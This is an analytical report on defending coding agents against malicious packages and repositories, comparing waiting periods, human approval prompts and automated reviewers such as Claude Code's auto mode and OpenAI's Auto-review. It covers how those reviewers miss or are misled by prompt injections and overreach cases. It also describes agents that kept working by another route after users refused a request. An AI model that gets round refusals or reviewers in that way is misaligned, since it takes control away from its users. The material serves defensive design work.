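A waiting period works only if somebody finds the malware before the time is up. Strand points to XZ Utils, a compression tool in which an attacker planted a backdoor in 2024 after spending years gaining the maintainer's trust. Datadog Security Labs expects more attackers to delay the harmful part of their code as waits become common, and notes that code takes longer to discover if it doesn't run during installation. This isn't a reliable way to stay hidden, since the first version of the agent-framework malware didn't run during installation and was gone within about an hour. A longer wait helps against a patient attacker only if people keep examining the release in the meantime.

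Squatted names are harder to catch than hijacked releases because far fewer people are watching them. The median of 3.1 hours comes from packages such as axios, which a great many companies depend on. The key-stealing package on PyPI averaged about 840 downloads a month and lasted more than three and a half years. A package under an invented name would more likely resemble that one, since only people and agents who make a particular mistake would install it. If it contains malware from the first day and no scanner recognises it, even a thirty-day wait may provide no protection.

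A waiting period works better against a squatter who publishes an empty package first and adds the malware later. By then the project looks old enough to avoid a thin-history warning, but the new version has its own upload date and still has to wait. The wait has to apply to each release, because a harness that checks only the date a package first appeared would miss the malicious version.

Waiting periods used to have a gap on PyPI, because an attacker with stolen credentials could add a new file to an old release. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects files added to a release after 14 days, and that it knows of no case in which anyone had used the method. uv measures the age of each file separately, so its wait also covers files added within those 14 days.

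### Repositories, skills and editor extensions

The age-limit settings in npm, pnpm, pip and uv don't apply when an agent clones a repository with git. A clone normally fetches whatever is in the repository at that moment, including changes made a minute earlier. Installers can also fetch packages from git repositories, and Astral states that uv's age limit doesn't cover those.

A harness could apply its own waiting period to repositories, but it would have to choose carefully which date to count from. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying change, not the release date. Code that is 100 days old in the git history but was released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait. The repository's creation date on GitHub avoids that problem but doesn't reveal a recent change to an old project.

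Refusing new repositories would also be worse for users than refusing new package releases, because a new project has no older version to fall back on. A user who wants a popular new tool would get nothing. It makes more sense to warn users about new repositories than to refuse them, and to let users go ahead if they have the full address from a reliable source.

ClawHub has its own command for installing skills, so the package installers' settings don't cover them either. If a skill has the agent install an npm package, npm's waiting period applies to that package but not to the skill's instructions and scripts. Delaying each new version of a skill would help against the attacks that Zenity Labs described, in which copied skills turned malicious later. The harness could keep the version it has already checked and hold back updates for a few days.

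Editor extensions have limited protection of this kind. By default, Microsoft's VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours. The delay doesn't apply to first-time installations, manual updates, or extensions from several trusted publishers. A two-hour delay would have been too short to keep out the tampered Claude Code extension, which was available in Cursor's separate marketplace for about 11 hours.

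## What to ask a human to approve, and when

A fixed rule can't settle every case. A twelve-day-old repository may be the one the user wanted, and a warning about its short history only leaves the decision to a person. A lot then depends on what that person is asked to approve.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found approval gates in 15. Most of these gates require approval for one command or tool call at a time. This suits the harness, which executes commands one by one, better than it suits the user, who asked for a working project and has no particular view on any single command.

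### Five things a person can approve

The table compares five things a harness could ask a human to approve while an agent sets up a downloaded project. The frequencies are rough estimates for a project with a few dozen packages.

| The person approves | How often the agent stops | What the person can judge | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each command | Up to dozens of times per task | Whether a short, familiar command fits the task | Anything a script or installer does once it starts |
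| Each new dependency | Once per package, or once per list of packages | Whether the name, publisher and source look right | A hijacked release of the right package |
| The first run of downloaded code | About once per project, and again if the code changes | Whether to trust this source on this machine | Harmful code from a source that looks sound |
| A whole plan | Once per task | Whether the steps match the request | Downloads that the plan doesn't list |
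| A standing rule | Once, when the user sets it | Whether a kind of action is acceptable in general | Every bad case that an "allow" rule covers |

Approving each command interrupts the user most. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a request to rework a login module can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of prompts in 112 small tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or deleting. Gemini CLI stopped 2.2 times per task on average, Copilot 1.3 times, Claude Code 0.9 and Codex 0.4. A script answered the prompts and chose "don't ask again" wherever it could, so a user who never chose that option would see at least as many.

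A question about new dependencies is easier to answer, because a person can compare a package's name and publisher with what the project is supposed to do. npm and pnpm already have a narrow version of this, in which the user approves the packages that may run install scripts, but it doesn't cover code that runs later, when a program loads the package. Asking about every indirect dependency separately would again produce too many prompts, so the harness should run its pre-install check first and then ask about all the packages still in doubt in a single list.

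The harness should ask for approval before downloaded code first runs, because that is when the code can start to act. By then the harness has the files and a record of where they came from, so it can show the person more than it could before the download. If a package executes code during installation, that counts as a run, and the harness must ask before installing it.

Approving an agent's plan is the least tiring kind of approval for a human reviewer. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. A plan is easy to compare with the original request, but it leaves out downloads that the agent learns of only as it works, so approving the plan shouldn't count as approving those downloads.

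Asking for approval only at the end of a task would be too late for downloaded code. Yet *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents mostly carry out a task from start to finish before the user inspects the result. The 48 participants in that study preferred to confirm intermediate steps, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

Asking for approval just before downloaded code first runs seems like the best default, with any doubtful new packages included in the same request. Ordinary edits inside the project folder don't each need approval if the user can reverse them.

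### What "python3 setup.py" leaves out

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. In 105 of them, the user's part in approving actions contributed to the problem. Of those, 80 involved a user who had switched to automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't tell the user enough. The reports show how approval fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, because people tend to write public reports when something has gone badly wrong.

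One of the uninformative prompts asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command runs the Python code in a file called setup.py. Thousands of legitimate projects have a file with that name, and a squatter's copy of any of them would produce the same prompt. The prompt doesn't show who wrote the file or how the agent found the project. The file may also start other scripts or download more code, and a user who approves the command approves all of that too. Even a Python expert would have no basis for an answer without opening the file.

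Many people would not open setup.py before approving a request to run it. In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues reported on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they skim them. Some look at one part of the request, with 32% checking which file it names and 25% concentrating on the command or title. Neither habit helps with "python3 setup.py", because the command and file name don't show what the script does. These figures are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers may well be lower.

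Showing a longer command doesn't solve the problem. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrapped the edit in error handling and a verification step, and its longest command for such tasks ran to 330 characters. A user has to read all of that to find the part that changes the file. With downloaded code, the important part is usually outside the command. Zhong and colleagues describe a project with a malicious dependency, whose build script reads the user's private login key and changes the terminal's settings. The approval prompt would show only the routine command that builds the project.

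### A request that a person can judge

The following request is for the same action. The project and its details are invented.

```
RUN CODE FROM A NEW PROJECT?

You asked      "clone earbud-tools and set it up"
Source         github.com/example-org/earbud-tools
               revision 4e1b7c9
How found      Web search. Three projects have this name, and
               you did not say whose you wanted.
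History        Created 12 days ago. 40 stars. The owner has
               no older projects.
Will run       python3 setup.py
               It starts one more script and installs 6
               packages, 2 of which have install scripts.
Can reach      Your home folder, including saved passwords,
               and any internet address
Undo           You can restore changed files. You cannot take
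               back anything the code reads and sends out.
Not known      What the scripts download while they run

IN SHORT       Code from a 12-day-old project could read your
               saved passwords and send them to a stranger.

[Run this revision once]     [Run without passwords or internet]
[Show the script]            [Compare the three projects]
[Refuse this command]        [Run nothing from this project]
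```

The harness should fill in these lines from its own records and from GitHub, because the model could repeat whatever claims are in the project's README. The lines about what will run are the hardest to get right. A program can list the files and packages that a script refers to but can't fully predict what the script will do, which is why there is a "Not known" line. The "Can reach" line has to describe limits that the harness actually enforces. Without a sandbox, the accurate entry is everything the user's account can reach.

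Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether a user can undo an action, because practitioners already consider this. For example, they worry less about deleting a file if a backup exists. In the survey, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. That preference makes sense for an agent editing a project, but it is risky with outside code, because a program that has only read a password can still send it to someone else, and restoring a backup can't undo that.

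The short summary near the end of the request follows a proposal by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Their example is a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the last request reveals the problem. They therefore propose that a request should:

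- quote the user's original instruction,
- show the exact action about to run,
- state the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones,
- link each claim to evidence that the user can open, and mark gaps as gaps.

In a test of the idea, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about simulated agent actions, half of them unsafe. With a conventional short prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's instruction and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. The proposed design, which presents the same facts as the log but connects them, lowered it to 24.2%.

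Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. The further gain from the log to the connected version is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the connected version was 7.9 percentage points better, but the plausible range ran from almost 20 points better to about 4 points worse. Only 20 people used each version. They also knew they were reviewing an agent's proposals, and half of the proposals were unsafe, which presumably kept them alert. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for software downloads.

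The new design did no better than the log when a violation depended on a link across several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each. Downloads often form chains like this, so a one-sentence summary may be too short, and the request may need to show the chain.

Better requests take longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and 33 with the connected design. Approvals of legitimate actions also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Answering thirty connected-design requests in an afternoon would take about a quarter of an hour, and few people would keep that up. A harness therefore has to ask rarely to get good answers, which is another reason to ask about the first run of new code rather than every command.

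The two kinds of refusal at the bottom of the example address a problem from Salerno's interviews. After one practitioner refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents look for another way when one fails, and users often want them to. But someone who refuses setup.py because its author is a stranger doesn't want the agent to run the script's commands one at a time. "Run nothing from this project" rules that out, provided the harness enforces it rather than just passing the message to the model.

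### Approval for exact contents

Suppose the user reads setup.py, finds it harmless and approves it. The agent then downloads an update, or edits the file to fix an error, and runs "python3 setup.py" again. The command hasn't changed, but the user approved the earlier version of the file. The same problem occurs on a larger scale when a later version of a skill is malicious, or when an attacker hijacks the next release of a package the user has already approved by name.

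An approval should therefore cover exact contents. The harness can check these with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if any of the contents change. When the user approves a run, the harness stores the fingerprints of the downloaded files along with the command, the folder and the settings. Just before the run, it calculates the fingerprints again. If anything differs from what it stored, the approval lapses and the user gets a new request, which can show what changed. Real products have sometimes run something different from what the prompt showed, so the harness should use the same stored copy for the prompt and the run.

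OpenClaw, the assistant from the ClawHub tests, does part of this on machines connected to it. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an approval applies to one exact command in one folder and, where possible, to one script file. If that file changes between the approval and the run, OpenClaw refuses to run it, though the documentation describes this check as best-effort. A change to a second file that the script loads could still alter what the script does, so a firmer guarantee has to cover everything the script loads.

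An approval that covers a whole project folder would lapse constantly, because setting up the project creates new files and the agent may edit others. The harness could instead keep an untouched copy of the downloaded code and check only that copy. The copy won't include code that a script downloads while running, so the harness must either block such downloads or check each one separately.

Package installers use version numbers for the same purpose. When a user approves a package's install script, npm by default records the exact version that the user reviewed. One option records only the name, which also approves every future version. Another approves all the packages still waiting for review at once, with very little actual review. The installer aube lets users approve one exact version or several, but not a range such as "any version from 2.0 to 3.0". aube's *Lifecycle scripts* explains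 that an exact version is meant to show that somebody has audited that particular build. Users can still give up this protection by approving a bare name, which covers every version.

The drawback is another approval request whenever a package with an install script updates. Few packages need such a script, so this is tolerable, especially if a waiting period makes updates arrive in batches.

### Standing rules and the habit of choosing "ask"

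With a standing rule, the user decides once that the agent may always or never do something, and the harness applies that decision from then on. This is meant to end the interruptions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested whether such rules also protect people better.

The study had 113 participants, none of whom worked in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For another group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money,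 sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private data.

The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action and 54% in the group with the model. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in the rules group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

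This happened because most of the rules left each decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four of theirs. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions, while the group that had to approve everything let through only 40% of the same actions. If the people with rules had been equally strict when asked, their group would have blocked about 61% of the unwanted actions, which is no worse than approving everything by hand.

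Nobody knows why the rules group was less strict. Even with automatic refusals included, the group let through 60% of all the unwanted actions, so the difference can't be entirely due to the most cautious people choosing "never" and dropping out of the count. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling a high degree of control.

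The result is limited because nothing real was at stake and Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Excluding those people gives a similar result but leaves only 16 in the rules group. The difference between the rules group and the group with the model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study also covered everyday tasks, and a programmer setting rules for packages might be more decisive. Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the saving in total time was too small to be reliable once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

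The four categories were broad, which may explain some of the hesitation. "Never spend money" would have blocked the taxi that the user needed. But even for private data, where "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, just 10 of 35 participants chose it. Software practitioners sounded firmer in Salerno's survey, where 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% said the same of administrator rights. Yan's participants, however, had to commit before knowing which cases would come up, which is harder than giving an opinion in a survey.

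Rules for downloads can be narrower and so easier to agree on. A company could always allow the exact package versions in a lockfile it has reviewed, and never allow code from a project to run with administrator rights. Everything else would need a person's approval. pnpm now lets users record a decision about a package's install script before anyone installs the package, so a team can agree in advance on what to allow and what to block.

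Rules that people make mid-task are riskier. Many prompts offer "always allow" or "don't ask again", which is tempting after repeated prompts. Zhong and colleagues found that the suggested rule is often either too broad or too narrow. For the one-word replacement, Codex offered to stop asking about a command that can edit any file, while a rule for the exact command would never have applied again. For setup.py, a rule allowing every command that starts with "python3" would cover nearly any program an attacker could write. Zhong and colleagues suggest basing rules on which files a program may open, whatever command opens them.

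Permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues found only two products that supported narrowing them again, OpenClaw and the administrator settings of Cursor. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) is a little more positive about commercial agents, finding that they generally let users change their permissions over time, while most of the 21 research proposals it reviewed did not. ChatGPT's agent mode was an exception, as the paper found no way to set permissions for its remote browser. Users may not use these settings even when they exist, so it would help if "always allow" expired after a few weeks or at the end of the project.

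A harness shouldn't create rules automatically from the user's clicks. Some of Salerno's interviewees said they clicked through familiar prompts without looking closely, or approved requests with little thought because they were rushing to deliver something. Ten approvals in a row may only mean that the user was busy. Yan suggests a safer approach, in which the harness proposes a narrow rule after several similar decisions and the user confirms it.

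### Runs with nobody to ask

An agent that works overnight or in an automated build may reach an approval gate when nobody is there to respond. The harness can stop the run, refuse the action and let the agent continue, or postpone the decision while the agent does work that doesn't depend on it.

Stopping to wait for approval is safe, and it is the right choice when the rest of the task needs the new code. But it can waste a whole night if the agent requests a single package at eleven in the evening.

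When the user can't be reached, refusing a command that needs approval lets the agent keep working, and OpenClaw does this by default. How much this hinders the agent depends on how many harmless actions are refused. Hossain and colleagues tested a gate with no human behind it, which blocked every action that its monitor flagged or couldn't assess. They used two small open models in 240 runs with malicious material and 240 without. The gate reduced the number of malicious runs in which unsafe actions went ahead from 110 to 13, and the number of harmless tasks completed from 214 to 206. The added safety was worth that small loss. But when the monitor had only partial records of the agent's activity, blocking everything uncertain reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%. Downloaded code is probably closer to this second case, since a harness can seldom predict what an unfamiliar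 script will do.

The refusal should cover the project or package, not just the one command, because at night no user would notice the agent trying to get the code another way.

Deferring approval loses less work. For example, when a package has an install script that nobody has approved, pnpm skips the script and writes the package's name into a settings file with a placeholder, which the user later changes to "true" or "false". Some packages won't work until then, but the agent can continue with the parts of the project that don't need them.

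Zhong and colleagues built a more ambitious system called YoloFS, which lets a command run but holds back its changes to files until the user accepts them. In the meantime, the agent sees what the command changed and can reverse it. The team tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 ordinary-looking commands that secretly did damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 cases. In the other 3, it took the changes for normal, but YoloFS would still have held them for the user's review.

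This works for files because the system can keep the old version. It can't take back a password that a program has already sent over the internet, so YoloFS asks before a program opens sensitive files. For an overnight run, somebody has to decide beforehand whether to allow that access. New code shouldn't run unattended if it has access to passwords or an open internet connection. Yan suggests a countdown for actions that can be undone, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. With nobody watching, a countdown is automatic approval, so overnight runs shouldn't use one.

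Questions are easiest to deal with when the agent asks them before the user leaves. Wang and colleagues propose looking for unclear points in a request before the work starts. For a software project, the harness could find the repository, fetch it without running anything, list the packages named in it and ask the user about all the doubtful ones at once. This is a form of plan approval, except that the plan now contains real addresses and versions.

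Some questions will still come up later. The harness should save each one as a full request, with the source, the history and the exact contents, because a user who finds thirty bare command lines waiting in the morning will probably approve them all. It should also record what the agent did instead. In Salerno's survey, 58% of respondents wanted a lasting log of this kind.

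## How well people and automated reviewers catch dangerous commands

An approval gate protects users only if they refuse dangerous requests, and most people seem to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic published the result while announcing that Claude Code would by default have an automated reviewer check commands instead of asking users to approve them.

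### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered approval requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

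Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many approval requests, and it fits the browser research on repeated warnings. The size of the decline is less certain, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the later group may have included more people who were careless from the start.

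Fatigue can't explain most of the misses. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so shorter sessions or regular breaks would not prevent most misses.

People did better in Hossain's and Yan's experiments, where participants who saw ordinary approval requests stopped roughly half of the bad actions. But those participants did little besides judge requests, and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and saw only one bad command among a series of ordinary ones, which is closer to how programmers normally work.

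The 13.6% catch rate may not apply directly to other people. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and a developer with real passwords on the machine might read more closely. On the other hand, the testers may have read more closely than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic's post doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic was also replacing approval requests with its own product, and a low score for humans supported that decision. The true catch rate for working developers could easily be two or three times 13.6%, but it would be surprising if it were high.

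For downloads, on the other hand, the study probably overstates how well people catch dangerous commands. The command it used was visibly dangerous, so a tester who read it had a chance of catching it. The study didn't test commands like one that clones librepods from the wrong account, which looks just like the correct command. People would probably catch very few of these unless the approval request also showed where the project came from and how old it was.

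### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of approval requests. By August the figure was 97%, and Anthropic gives no reason for the rise. A high approval rate means that people get very little practice at refusing, but it doesn't prove they are careless, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them.

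Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at some questions than at others, which is reasonable. But people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, without having noticed any danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous commands. It does support asking people about things they have an opinion on.

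Many users have also chosen to see fewer approval requests. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. If people in the other three-quarters caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate, approval gates would stop about 10% of them overall, and the users' rules would lower that figure further.

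*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. That figure includes developers who did so only for a mild action, such as reading a file. The answers are self-reported, and participants came from LinkedIn posts, referrals and a paid survey site, so the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

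Even so, the survey undermines the common assumption that a team with good code review is also watching what its agents do. Code review covers only the changes an agent leaves in the project's code, which may look normal even if an install script has read a password and sent it elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't. Perhaps heavy users of agents both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. The result offers little support for the idea that awareness training would fix the problem.

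### When more requests lower safety

Asking reviewers about more actions can increase the number of dangerous ones that get through if the reviewers' attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) explored this in a simulation with no human participants, and the result depends on an assumption about how reviewers tire.

The simulation uses 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe and 83 as needing approval or blocking. A language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated person. That person's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many requests have come before:

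```
chance of catching = 1                          for the first C requests
                   = 1 - 0.02 x (requests - C)  after that
                     but never less than 0.2
```

If the person's capacity, C, is 25, they catch every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can therefore get through in two ways. With a high threshold, the harness asks about few actions and lets some dangerous ones run unseen. With a low threshold, the person sees nearly everything but is soon too tired to notice. The best setting lies in between:

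| Capacity | Best share of actions to send to the person | Dangerous actions that run at that setting | Dangerous actions that run if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that this pattern follows from the assumption that people tire. The percentages mean little outside the simulation, because two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and one person judged which ones were dangerous. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their judgments of the same actions agreed only moderately.

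The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous command, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% at first. To see roughly how this affects the argument, suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, including four dangerous ones spread evenly, and a person catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Someone who reviews all 100 catches 0.44 dangerous commands on average. If a filter selects 40 suspicious commands for review instead, the same person catches 0.51 on average when the selection includes three of the dangerous ones, and 0.34 when it includes only two.

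So asking less often improves safety only when the filter is good, and at these rates most of the dangerous commands run either way, though fewer requests still save the user's time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes a similar filter that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before Claude Code's automated reviewer was available. A small model approved the routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack.

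### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Auto mode is Anthropic's name for running Claude Code with an automated reviewer. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan. Each action the agent proposes goes through these steps:

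1. The harness applies the fixed rules that the user or company has written. A "deny" rule refuses the action, an "ask" rule normally stops for a human, and an "allow" rule usually lets the action run. Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the review.
2. If no rule applies, the harness allows actions that only read and edits to files in the project folder, apart from a few protected files such as its own settings.
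3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, a separate model. This includes most shell commands and network requests.
4. The reviewer compares the action with lists of what to block and allow, and with what the user has asked for.
5. If the reviewer allows the action, it runs. Otherwise the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the human. Auto mode resumes once the human approves an action.

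In an unattended run, the agent carries on without running the blocked action. The harness also blocks an action if the reviewer fails to return a verdict.

In the version that Anthropic described in March, step 4 had two stages. The model first made a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it chose to block, it reviewed the action again, this time reasoning before it decided. Most actions passed the first stage and skipped the second, which kept the cost down.

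The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholds the contents of files and web pages the agent has read so that a prompt injection in them can't reach the reviewer directly. A separate program scans those contents before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

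Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides the rules into hard and soft. A hard rule blocks an action whatever the user says. The built-in hard rule covers sending private data outside the user's trusted systems, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Soft rules block actions such as running downloaded code, deploying to production and overwriting a shared project's history, unless the user describes the exact action. For example, an explicit request to overwrite the history of a particular branch authorises the agent to do so, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

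The reviewer ignores auto-mode settings stored inside a project folder, since a downloaded repository could otherwise set its own permissions. If a company writes its own list of soft rules, that list replaces the built-in rules, including the one about downloaded code, unless the company adds a special entry that keeps the defaults.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic showed its reviewer the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen. It blocked 937 of them (89%), including nearly all of those the testers had blocked. Its block rate stayed the same however long the session had lasted. The comparison doesn't cover false alarms, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% needs to be read alongside other tests:

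| What Anthropic tested | Dangerous actions the reviewer allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 commands from the testers' study | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted (March) | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out (March) | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks from outside testers, before improvements | 12% |
| Artificial attacks from outside testers, after improvements | 7% |

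The March tests also included 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The quick first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

The 17% is probably the most informative of these figures because the cases came from real work. There were only 52 of them, however, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic hadn't found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

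The reviewer could easily make the same mistake with a download. A user who writes "clone librepods and set it up" has permitted the agent to run some code, but not necessarily a stranger's script from an account the user never named.

The fall from 12% to 7% comes from a two-week project with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

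The 7% covers both groups of attacks, including some that Anthropic had studied. If the reviewer originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, its new miss rate for those alone would be about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the rate doesn't predict how often the reviewer misses something in ordinary use.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, which weakens the comparison. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when he works on production systems. If others do the same, manual sessions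 involve riskier work and would contain more harmful actions even if manual approval were just as safe as auto mode.

In March, Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode was arguably a step backwards. This is consistent with the August result, in which the automated reviewer missed 11% of obvious dangers and the average tester missed 86%. Few people read every command for long, but an expert who does could still do better than the automated reviewer.

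### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, but it reviews far fewer actions. Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access, and anything within those limits runs without review. When the agent needs to go beyond them, for example to download a package, it has to request approval, and Auto-review sends that request to a separate agent instead of a person.

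*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

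According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but it rarely does. OpenAI intends it to block leaks of private data, searches for passwords, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions that are hard to reverse. Trębacz and colleagues add untrusted code to that list.

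After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry, taking the user's decision into account, and can still refuse it.

In OpenAI's own tests on artificial cases, the reviewer missed 9.7% of cases in which an agent overstepped its task, but only 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The miss rate for prompt injections rose to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or tampered with data, though they say most of the additional misses weren't serious. They also report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect such systems to offer firm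 guarantees.

The error rates can't show which company's reviewer is better, because each company wrote its own tests. Auto-review's main advantage may be the sandbox around it, which still limits actions the reviewer never sees. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes additional restrictions for the company's own staff, including a network policy that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

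### A comparison that Anthropic commissioned

In July 2026, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both Claude's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review on 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each scenario ten times. Anthropic commissioned the test but had not seen the scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

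With approval checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and using Auto-review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds. The test therefore shows that the Claude models were harder to deceive with these particular attacks, but it provides very little evidence about which reviewer catches more.

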